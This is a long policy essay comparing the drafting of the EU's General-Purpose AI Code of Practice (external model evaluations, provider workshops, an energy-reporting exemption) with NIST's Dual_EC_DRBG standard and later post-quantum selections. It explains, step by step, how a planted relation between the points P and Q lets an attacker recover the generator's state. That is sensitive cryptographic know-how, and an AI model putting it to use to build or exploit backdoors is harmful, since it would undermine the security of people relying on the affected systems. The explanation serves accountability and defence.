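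Signing the code has a weaker legal effect than following a cited standard, because it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the code meets the Act's requirements, but that opinion is not binding, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but they then have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that their own methods are good enough. Signing is probably easier for most companies, so the code can shape how they test their models almost as much as a standard would.

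### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

In JTC 21, engineers can help write clauses that their own employers will have to follow. The AI Office tried to avoid this with the code by appointing 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them partly for their independence, including having no financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Their members could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

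More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included model providers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. An opening consultation received 427 submissions by September 2024, and the chairs then published three drafts before the final text.

| Version | Published | Time for comments | Responses |
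|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Just under four weeks, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | About 158 on the general form |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

These periods are much shorter than the twelve weeks of an ISO enquiry or the WTO's usual 60 days. An association that wanted to consult its members about the first draft had to finish by noon on 28 November, the deadline on the feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs were also short of time, because the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which they missed by ten weeks.

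The process had no equivalent of the vote or the disposition of comments. Participants didn't have to reach consensus, and the chairs didn't have to answer each comment. This probably helped them produce a long technical document in nine months, but an outsider who wants to know why the chairs rejected a proposal has no table to consult.

### One testing requirement in four versions

The requirement that outside experts evaluate the most capable models was among the most disputed parts of the code. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and may lack expertise in fields such as biology. But giving outsiders access to an unreleased model takes engineers' time, may delay the release and creates a security risk.

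The AI Act doesn't specify when outside testing is appropriate. Recital 114, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The chairs therefore had to decide when it was appropriate and who should make that judgement.

Under the first draft, signatories were to enable independent experts to assess risks and safeguards throughout a model's life, again "as appropriate". Depending on how cautious it was, a company could have read this as a duty to bring in testers before every major release or as permission to do without them.

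The second draft was more specific about what providers should give evaluators on request: enough time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to the model. An industry position paper from February 2025, made public through a national lobbying register, objected that this went far beyond existing practice. It called for the code to accept assessment after release instead, including through outside research and "bug bounties" (rewards for people who report flaws).

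Under the third draft, signatories would have to obtain an outside assessment of a model before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", and help outsiders carry out more exploratory assessments after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the draft as a whole had considerably weaker safeguards than the first, but welcomed these requirements because they made it "harder for providers to self-exclude" from independent assessment. Nine days after the draft came out, interface (2025), a European think tank, called mandatory outside assessment "fiercely contested".

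Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own staff. There had been discussions about removing this requirement, according to a law firm's blog post, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), but the final text kept it. The chairs published no further draft in the more than three months between the deadline for comments on the third draft and the final text.

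A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. It can also skip it if it looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The final text is also narrower in that Appendix 3.5 calls only for outside *model evaluations*, whereas the third draft called for outside *risk assessments* that included them. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can help a novice make a toxin, and the company argues that its filters will prevent this in practice. An outside risk assessor would examine the whole argument, including how many people might try and how bad the result could be. An outside model evaluator could test whether the filters work, but might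 have no say on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Which of the reasons are public

The chairs did explain their general approach. They introduced each draft with a statement, and for the third they also set up a website with two sets of frequently asked questions and an "explainer" on parts of the code. Their drafting principles include proportionality, which they took to mean stricter measures for higher or more uncertain risks, and simpler ways for small companies to comply. They also wanted outside researchers and civil society to help collect evidence.

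The first exemption fits these principles well. If a company slightly changes a model that outsiders have just tested, a second full evaluation would cost a lot and probably reveal little. The second exemption presumably reflects a shortage of evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office has since held on what qualifications and independence evaluators need. The workshop suggests that the code's wording had not settled the matter.

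The chairs' reason for changing "risk assessments" to "model evaluations" is harder to guess. They may have accepted an argument that a company's judgement about acceptable risk is its own responsibility. They may have wanted to stay closer to the Act, whose recital mentions only testing. Or they may have been shortening a long document, since the final safety chapter has ten commitments and the third draft had sixteen. An auditor would draw very different conclusions from each explanation. If the change was a concession, someone asked for it, and others should have had a chance to reply.

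In the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had concentrated on streamlining the structure, clarifying, adding essential details and simplifying. They also said there that research on AI governance, international approaches and companies' own practices had informed the work, but did not link any of it to a particular measure.

Comparing the drafts only partly shows what the chairs were thinking. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that feedback included in the draft might not stay in the final code, and that where a passage hadn't changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A reader who finds the same sentence in two drafts therefore can't assume that the chairs considered and rejected the objections to it. The warning was honest and probably useful to participants at the time, but it weakens the best public evidence of the chairs'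 reasoning.

### What the Commission kept

Individual responses to the drafts were not published alongside them, although participants could publish their own. The minutes of the separate workshops for model providers were not made public either.

In December 2025 a researcher studying civil society's part in the drafting asked the Commission for these papers. By law the Commission has 15 working days to reply, or 30 with an extension. It replied on 10 February 2026, after the extended deadline. It listed the types of document it held and asked the researcher to narrow the application to 15 documents. The list included the participating organisations, five sets of workshop minutes, about 354 responses to the first draft and 427 submissions to the opening consultation. With the responses to the later drafts, the total was well over a thousand documents.

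The researcher replied that the limit of 15 had no specific basis in EU law, but offered to reduce the work by accepting only the responses on the safety and security chapter. The Commission later sent three more replies with attachments.

Someone who wants the papers on the code is still better placed than someone who wants JTC 21's minutes, because the Commission clearly holds those papers and the law on access to documents applies to them. The main difficulty is their volume. A researcher could eventually establish who objected to outside evaluation and on what grounds. But the responses wouldn't show which objections persuaded the chairs, because the respondents didn't know.

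Publishing the responses as they came in would have been simple. The feedback form could have asked each respondent for permission to publish and for a version without trade secrets, and 354 responses is not many for a consultation by a public authority. Participants could then have corrected each other's claims before the next draft.

### The dispute over access to the drafters

Model providers had more contact with the chairs than other participants. Besides the surveys and working group meetings, they could attend their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They argued that other participants were limited to large online meetings with little room for discussion.

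Campaigners also objected to Intellera and Wavestone, the consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting. In June 2025 the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that these firms had conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The independence rules for the 13 experts don't resolve this complaint, because consultants who organise meetings and summarise hundreds of responses can influence what a busy chair reads without drafting any of the code.

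The Commission had justified the workshops in advance by saying that providers are the main addressees of the code. Article 56 of the Act also gives providers a different role from other groups. The AI Office may invite all providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The Commission also promised to make the discussions transparent, for example by sharing minutes with the plenary, the full assembly of participants.

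The chairs openly listed the workshops among the main features of the process, along with the surveys, the working groups and meetings with governments and members of the European Parliament. They wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

There is a good case for some separate meetings. Only a provider knows how long it takes to give an outsider safe access to an unreleased model, and it won't describe its security weaknesses to a thousand people, some of whom work for competitors. But the companies that met the chairs separately were also the ones that outside experts would evaluate. If a company said in a workshop that such evaluations would delay each release by two months, an experienced evaluator might have shown that two weeks was enough, but only if the minutes included the claim and were available before the chairs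 had made up their minds.

The outcome doesn't prove either side right. The evaluation requirement would probably have disappeared if the providers had controlled the text, but its scope narrowed during the final round, which was the least visible to the public.

### Interpreting Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter requires signatories to allocate four internal responsibilities for managing systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), provide the people and money for them, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read the commitment.

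The report's summary describes three methods of interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also draws on general principles of EU law and on good practice in other safety-critical industries. These standard legal methods may well lead to sensible advice. The summary doesn't list drafting history, which lawyers often use when a text is unclear.

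Anyone could trace some of the drafting history by comparing the public drafts and reading the chairs' statements. The responses and workshop minutes would have added more. The Commission department that published the report also handled the researcher's request for those papers, so the department had a record of what participants wanted, even if it had no decision record from the chairs.

Suppose a small company asks whether one manager may both own a risk and provide assurance about it, which means checking that others manage it properly. A lawyer can argue from the purpose of Commitment 8 that the two jobs should be separate. But a participant may have raised this problem in 2025, and the chairs may have left the wording loose so that small companies could combine the roles. A few sentences from the chairs at the time would have answered the question. A later report can only offer the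 most reasonable reading, and the AI Office may prefer another.

### The energy exemption

The code's transparency chapter led to a more direct dispute. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including information about energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, a provider can base this information on the computing resources it used, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The code includes a form for the documentation but allows an exemption where energy data are missing.

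Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). His argument is strong because the Act already provides a fallback for when the exact figure is unknown. But a company that rents its computers may not get the information it needs for a decent estimate. The drafters may have had this in mind, but an explanation for the exemption should also include why the Act's fallback was not enough.

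Lagodinsky first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the law. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. He then went to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested such an act so that the code would apply uniformly. Anjinho wanted a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines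 assisting AI Act implementation* (2026).

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October. Its announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), describes the result as encouragement to the Commission, which is milder than a formal recommendation.

Thirteen outside experts wrote the exemption and then finished their work. The Commission accepted the code but says that it judges it only as a whole. If that is right, nobody in office has to explain the exemption to someone who thinks it is unlawful. The Commission took a similar position in the Ombudsman's inquiry into JTC 21, but CEN and CENELEC still exist and can revise their standards.

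### Who can challenge the code now

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) notes that the AI Office asked about independent external evaluations in some of them. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

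The code would be difficult to challenge directly in court. The EU courts can annul acts of the EU institutions, but outside experts wrote the code. Article 263 of the EU treaty also excludes recommendations and opinions, and that exclusion probably covers the Commission's opinion of August 2025. The objection procedure for harmonised standards doesn't apply to the code either.

This would change if the Commission adopted the implementing act that Lagodinsky wanted. Governments could then ask the Court of Justice to annul it, and a company could bring a case if the act affected it directly. The Commission would also have to state its reasons under Article 296, so it would have more to explain than it does while the code remains voluntary.

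A provider can seek a court ruling indirectly by declining to sign the code, using its own methods and waiting for the AI Office to object. If the Commission fines it for breaching the Act, the provider can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Court would then have to decide what the Act requires, whatever the code says. This is risky, because a fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

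Such a case could well be about external evaluation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, and the recital mentions them only as one option, "as appropriate". The firm requirement is in the code, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that its own testing satisfies the Act. The AI Office would then need to show why internal testing is inadequate for that model, and the chairs' reasons for making outside evaluation the default would be useful evidence.

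Other people can complain about how a provider behaves. The Commission has set up a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's work. An evaluator could use the complaints tool to report that a signatory had wrongly claimed its model was "similarly safe" to an older one. But a complaint about one company won't remove the exemption for "similarly safe" models, even if the evaluator thinks it is too generous.

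For that, someone would have to persuade the AI Office to revise the code, and signatories would then have to sign the new version. The Act allows the Office to encourage and facilitate updates, particularly as standards emerge, and the third draft also mentioned advances in technology and new systemic risks as reasons. Anyone can write to the Office to propose a change, but it has no duty to open a review when an outsider finds a mistake.

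## The NIST random number standard with a suspected back door

Cryptographers believe that a participant deliberately made a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worse, which nobody alleged in the disputes over the EU's AI rules. NIST writes cryptographic standards for the civilian part of the US government, and companies around the world adopt them. By law it must consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones.

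In June 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, a guideline with four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied two of them, including the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG). Dual_EC_DRBG relied on two fixed numbers whose origin nobody outside the NSA could explain.

### How the back door works

Encryption depends on keys that an attacker can't guess. A computer usually collects a short unpredictable seed, for example from electrical noise, and stretches it into as many random-looking bits as it needs. It keeps an internal number, called the state, and uses it to calculate both the next output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including the keys.

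Dual_EC_DRBG does its calculations on an elliptic curve, the set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. There is a rule for adding two of these points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q together gives a point written sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s has 78 digits, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from Q and sQ.

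The standard specifies two points, P and Q. John Kelsey, one of its two official authors, outlined the steps in slides from December 2013, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. With s as the current state, the generator does the following:

1. It calculates sQ, converts the point to a number, drops a few bits and outputs the rest.
2. It calculates sP and converts that point to a number, which becomes the new state.

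If P and Q are unrelated random points, the output does not give away the state. But whoever supplies the points can pick Q, choose a secret number d, and calculate the other point from it:

**P = dQ**

That person can then attack the generator as follows:

1. The attacker obtains one block of output. This is often easy, because many internet protocols send some random numbers unencrypted at the start of a secure connection.
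2. On the smallest curve in the standard, the generator drops 16 of 256 bits. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for them, and for each one uses the curve's equation to find a candidate for the point sQ.
3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the point that gives the next state.
4. The attacker runs the generator forward from each candidate state and keeps the one that matches the next output. From then on, the attacker can predict everything the generator produces until it gets a new seed.

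Someone who doesn't know d would have to calculate it from P and Q, which nobody can do in practice. But an intruder who can alter a product's software can replace Q with a point of their own. According to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), this appears to have happened to Juniper, an American maker of network equipment. The paper cites a Bloomberg report that a group linked to the Chinese government changed the points in Juniper's software in 2012.

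The points look the same whether or not somebody knows d, so no test of the finished standard can show whether anyone does. The only useful evidence is a record of how the points were chosen. A designer can provide this by generating them from a published seed with a one-way function, which makes it infeasible to plant a known d. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG need to know where the points came from to know whether they are protected at all. In the bicycle helmet example, a missing rationale makes the drop height hard to contest but does not change how well the helmet protects.

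### Who supplied the points, and who asked about them

The work began in 1998 in X9, an ANSI-accredited banking standards committee. NIST provided the editor, and the NSA contributed two generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which entered the draft in 2003. X9's drafts were not public, and few academics took part. In 2005 NIST started its own publication in parallel, with much of the same text and the same people.

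NIST's version officially lists two authors, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, both of NIST. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) contrasts this with Kelsey's later statement that the points came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". NIST had named the NSA in the acknowledgements rather than as an author, so a reader could not easily tell that an intelligence agency had written part of the standard.

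On 27 October 2004, NIST staff asked a contact at Cygnacom, a security company involved in the work, where the points came from. The cryptographer Bart Preneel gives NIST's account of the answer in his report for the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014): "NSA had told not to talk about it." The email itself, which came out later, gave more detail, describing Q as in essence the public key for some random private key. In elliptic curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number and the public key is a point multiplied by it, so the email described the relation that makes the back door possible.

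The NSA also told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. Steve Lipner, a security specialist at Microsoft who took part in the same review, thought this might be literally true. Even if it was, it would not have helped users, because the NSA could truthfully have said the same if it had generated d securely and kept it.

The Canadian company Certicom had also noticed the problem by then, and in early 2005 it began trying to patent both the back door and ways to prevent it. Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* concludes from the filing history that the NSA was told about the back door by 2005, even if it hadn't known already. Certicom's application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard.

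X9 discussed the danger at a meeting. According to Kelsey, it "didn't seem like a real threat", and the obvious solution was to generate new points verifiably. The committee decided against this because at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. Instead, it gave implementers a method for generating their own points. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used the method.

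The option to use other points formally answered the objection, but most customers had good reasons not to take it up. The standard advised readers to use the NSA's points "to avoid using potentially weak points". A product also had to include those points to pass NIST's validation programme, and companies needed that validation to sell to federal agencies.

The NSA wanted to protect existing investment in the algorithm, which the Defense Department was already using. Preneel found compatibility a very weak reason to leave this standard alone, though it is often a good one, because two devices can communicate even if they generate their random numbers differently. NIST could have allowed other points without breaking any existing product or its certification.

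### The warnings of 2006 and 2007

In early 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and separately Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, published papers showing that the generator's output was biased. The bias was small, but it meant that the algorithm failed the basic requirement for a generator of this kind. Both papers appeared after NIST's deadline for comments but before NIST had finished editing the text.

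NIST could have removed the bias by having the generator drop more bits, which would also have made the back door impractical. If the generator dropped 128 bits instead of 16, for example, the attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 65,536. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also took part in the review, suggested that the NSA might have argued against the change because of its effect on the back door.

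In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible back door at Crypto, a major cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier then wrote a column about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. But NIST was unlikely to find such evidence, because the NSA was the only likely holder of those numbers and was not going to publish them.

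NIST staff later told the reviewers that the staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Shumow and Ferguson's presentation was enough to answer the second question. The burden of proof for an unexplained value in a standard should probably fall on the person who supplied it.

The algorithm stayed in the standard for years. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote in *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (cr.yp.to blog, 2014) that NIST issued 73 validation certificates for implementations of it between July 2008 and March 2014. Kostyuk and Landau also cite a Reuters report that the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. Developers who used that product could therefore get the suspect generator without choosing it.

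In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. It published a draft without the algorithm in April 2014. The final revision followed on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

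NIST explained the removal much better than it had explained the original choice. It acknowledged that generating new points might solve the problem, but dropped the algorithm after its own analysis and comments showing that the public had no confidence in it. Its explanation therefore covered both alternatives and objections. NIST already had most of the technical information in 2007, so the new factor was the published evidence about the NSA's intentions.

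### How the outside review worked

In February 2014 NIST's director asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a standing advisory body, to organise a review. The committee appointed seven outside experts: Preneel, Felten, Lipner, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf of Google, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, Ellen Richey of Visa, and Fran Schrotter of ANSI. Schrotter had long experience of standards procedure, but ANSI accredits X9, and an auditor would want to know about that connection.

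The experts held two conference calls and one full-day meeting, and most delivered their reports in June. US law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. The separate reports were useful because they show where the experts disagreed and what each had been able to check. The main committee then adopted a short summary on 14 July.

The experts had little time and limited access to the original papers. NIST offered to describe the content of any document they wanted, but it could not hand over internal papers until lawyers had cleared them. The NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release, and nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting. Members of the main committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, who included a microbiologist and a Lockheed Martin executive, could see the originals because they counted as special government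 employees, a status the outside cryptographers did not have.

The reports differ on how much access the panel had. Cerf wrote that access was completely open and included freedom-of-information material that NIST had volunteered. Rivest wrote that such material was unavailable. Richey had seen no original documents except legal ones, and Preneel had looked only briefly at some of the released papers. The summary praises NIST for being open and transparent, so people who read only the summary could easily overestimate how much of the original evidence the panel examined.

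Cerf, Felten, Richey and Schrotter all praised NIST's openness or candour. Preneel found NIST's explanation plausible and judged that it had been negligent, but without the source documents he couldn't tell whether it had been complicit or whether someone had put pressure on its staff. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith, but thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Rivest called this almost certain.

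### What the experts found

NIST's own staff had identified four causes, which Kelsey lists in his 2015 slides, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*: reliance on the NSA, an insular editing committee, the way the group worked together, and poor record-keeping.

NIST relied on the NSA largely because it was short of experts. It had four cryptographers when it approved the algorithm, and none specialised in elliptic curves. Its staff concentrated on the generators they understood and left Dual_EC_DRBG to the NSA, which had designed it. Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had deferred extensively to the NSA.

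There was some reason for this deference. In the 1970s the NSA changed parts of an IBM design that became the Data Encryption Standard. Cryptographers suspected sabotage, but eventually found that the changes protected the standard against an attack that was not publicly known at the time. The NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the standard. It did not explain either decision, so outsiders could not tell at the time which was helpful and which was harmful. Felten noted that NIST has no written record of how the key came to be shortened.

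According to Kelsey, the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism. Dual_EC_DRBG had a champion on the committee, and members wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Felten thought that a committee like X9 will often accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. This can be a sensible way to reach consensus. But NIST is supposed to use its own judgement, and its mistake was to adopt much of the result without checking it properly.

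Poor record-keeping made this harder to investigate. Lipner found that NIST had answered questions about the algorithm informally and had not fully tracked or documented its answers. NIST therefore struggled to establish what it had decided and why. Kelsey says that each author managed projects in their own way, and that old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to find. Preneel warned that a full reconstruction would have to cover 17 years and three standards bodies, and that some of what happened was probably never written down.

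### What they recommended

The individual reports contain the most useful proposals for an auditor. In its summary, the main committee asked for more discipline in "carefully and openly documenting" the development of standards, and urged NIST to consider all the experts' recommendations. Preneel was much more specific, asking for version control for all drafts from an early stage, documentation of all design decisions, and "detailed and individual dispositions for each and every comment received".

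Together, these three records would have helped a reader in 2014 find out why the generator dropped only 16 bits. Version control would have shown when that number entered the text and whether anyone had tried to change it. A design record would have given the reason for it, and the answer to Gjøsteen's comment would have explained why nobody had changed the design because of the bias. If the only reason was that the NSA thought a fix unnecessary, somebody would have had to write that down where other cryptographers could object.

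Several experts recommended how NIST should handle secret advice. Rivest wanted all communication between NIST and the NSA about standards to be in writing and public. Lipner would let NIST consider a classified evaluation if it also published an unclassified one with consistent results. He also wanted to exclude any constant whose origin NIST could not explain, a rule that would have kept Dual_EC_DRBG out of the standard in 2006.

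Richey proposed that each standard have a project file showing who raised each issue, when, and how NIST resolved it. One person would be responsible for the file. Contributions from anyone with a conflict of interest would go into the file and might need an independent review. For complex standards, someone would check the answers to comments before publication. Lipner suggested using the kind of software used to track bugs, so that no concern could be lost because somebody forgot to reply.

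Lipner and Richey disagreed about who should settle a dispute between NIST and the NSA. Lipner wanted NIST to take such disputes to the White House if necessary. Richey advised against appealing to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit and impartiality. Her concern seems justified, because a president may value intelligence more than a strong standard. Publishing the dispute between the agencies would at least let users decide whether they still trusted the resulting standard.

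### What NIST committed itself to

NIST set out its new rules in NISTIR 7977, which it published as a draft in February 2014, revised in early 2015 and completed in 2016. In its February 2015 reply to the review, NIST described the changes in the revised draft. It would disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless there was a clear legal obstacle, and even then it would try to disclose what it could. It would also generally publish its analyses of algorithms, explain why it had chosen a particular way to develop a standard, and keep more systematic records.

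NIST also promised an appeals mechanism, but only for complaints that it had not followed its process. Someone who thought an algorithm was unsafe would need to find a procedural fault, as with appeals under the ANSI rules. In its reply, NIST repeated Preneel's request for an individual answer to every comment, but it promised to disclose the comments and did not mention answering each one. Kelsey was clearer in his slides that year, saying that NIST would address every comment in public.

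The 2016 version added two safeguards, according to Kostyuk and Landau. NIST would accept submissions to proposed standards only in writing, and it would name the NSA or any other agency that helped design one. Individual NSA employees could remain anonymous, because the law protects some of their names. This is a reasonable compromise, since a reader mainly needs to know that the contribution came from an intelligence agency.

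NIST also hired more cryptographers, and by 2019 it had more than three times as many as when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. This may have mattered as much as the paperwork, because a written answer to a technical objection is little use if its author has to ask the NSA what to say. Kelsey thought the procedural changes alone would mostly not be enough to stop another such attack.

### Selection reports in the post-quantum competition

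A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography that now protects the internet, including systems based on elliptic curves. NIST announced in 2015 that it would develop standards to resist such attacks, and received 82 submissions from people in 25 countries. Nearly everyone called the process a competition, but NIST avoided the term. Under NISTIR 7977, a competition would have had a single winner and other fixed requirements, and NIST wanted to be free to choose several algorithms.

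NIST published a report after each round, explaining which candidates it had kept or dropped. In the third-round report, in July 2022, NIST selected one method for establishing encryption keys, called Kyber, and three for digital signatures. It wrote that choosing between Kyber and two similar methods, NTRU and Saber, had been difficult. It found the mathematical assumption behind Kyber's security marginally more convincing, and Kyber also performed well. It added that it might choose NTRU instead if it could not complete agreements over patents by the end of 2022.

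A supporter of NTRU could dispute each of these reasons, and the public knew of one event that could reopen the choice. The table compares what outsiders could learn about Dual_EC_DRBG and Kyber when NIST chose them.

| Question | Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Kyber, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What did NIST decide? | The algorithm and both points | The algorithm; NIST settled some details later, after public discussion |
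| Which alternatives did it consider? | Three other generators, all approved too | All the rival submissions, with reasons for dropping them |
| On what evidence? | Nothing to show how the NSA chose the points | Published designs, attacks and speed tests |
| Who took part? | Two NIST authors; the NSA in the acknowledgements | Named designers and NIST staff, but not every contact with the NSA |
| Which objections did people make? | Comments, without a full record of the answers | Comments and a public mailing list, with some answers from NIST |
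| What would reopen the decision? | No stated trigger | Failure to complete the patent agreements |

In its fourth-round report, in March 2025, NIST completed its choice among the remaining methods for establishing keys. It selected HQC as a backup for Kyber because HQC relies on different mathematics and might survive if someone broke Kyber. The closest alternative, BIKE, had smaller keys and messages, but NIST had more confidence in the estimate of how often HQC's decryption would fail. An attacker can sometimes use such failures to recover a key. NIST also explained that it was not standardising another candidate, Classic McEliece, at that point, partly because ISO was already considering it and two incompatible standards might result.

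Such reports don't guarantee a good choice. In 2022 NIST kept a method called SIKE for further study because its keys were attractively small, and within weeks two researchers showed how to break it on an ordinary computer. But they could do this because the full design was public, and they did it before NIST had standardised SIKE.

### The argument over Kyber-512

Kyber comes in three sizes, and the smallest, Kyber-512, is the most disputed. NIST wanted it to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher. It estimated that breaking AES-128 would take about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. By late 2022, better attacks had cast doubt on whether Kyber-512 still met this target, so NIST asked on its public mailing list whether to include it in the standard. NIST thought Kyber-512 should be included, and explained its calculation there.

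The known attacks on Kyber need an enormous amount of memory, and reading from it takes a lot of time and resources. NIST argued that estimates that counted only arithmetic therefore made the attacks look too easy. In October 2023 Bernstein published a long criticism of how NIST had accounted for this, accusing NIST of multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and each step needs 2²⁵ arithmetic operations plus memory access equivalent to 2³⁵ operations. Adding the two gives slightly more than 2³⁵ operations per step, so the whole attack takes the equivalent of about 2¹³⁵ operations, which is below the AES-128 target. Someone who mistakenly multiplied them would get 2⁶⁰ per step and 2¹⁶⁰ for the attack, which is far above the target.

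Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, replied that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis. He said the question had no scientifically certain answer and intelligent people could hold different views, but he maintained that Kyber-512 met the target. Bernstein is right that costs within a step should be added together, but correcting the sum would not settle whether Kyber-512 meets the target. The result also depends on how expensive the memory would be, and nobody has built anything close to the machine the attack needs.

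Bernstein also had an interest in the outcome, because he was a designer of NTRU Prime, a rival method. But he had co-designed one of the winning signature methods too, so he was not simply a disappointed competitor. Readers can check both his arithmetic and NIST's without trusting either. This is a big improvement on 2007, when NIST's answer to Schneier contained no analysis to examine.

When NIST published the standard in August 2024, it kept the smallest size, renamed ML-KEM-512, but recommended the middle size, ML-KEM-768, as the default because of its larger safety margin. People who accept Bernstein's criticism can therefore follow the standard without using the size he objects to. He has continued to argue against the NSA's preferences in a related dispute about post-quantum keys in internet standards.

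### Using freedom-of-information requests as an audit

Much of what outsiders know about Dual_EC_DRBG came from requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. In March 2014, for example, Watson Ladd asked NIST for all documents about who had written the standard, and MuckRock published his request as *Dual EC_NIST*. Felten's report quotes NIST's 2007 letter to Schneier and cites a copy in an online collection of papers that NIST released in response to such requests.

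The law covers more than the EU rules did in the dispute over JTC 21, because NIST wrote much of the standard itself and kept files on it. A requester can still get only what somebody wrote down and kept. X9 is a private committee and doesn't have to answer requests, but people can ask NIST for the copies of X9 papers in its files.

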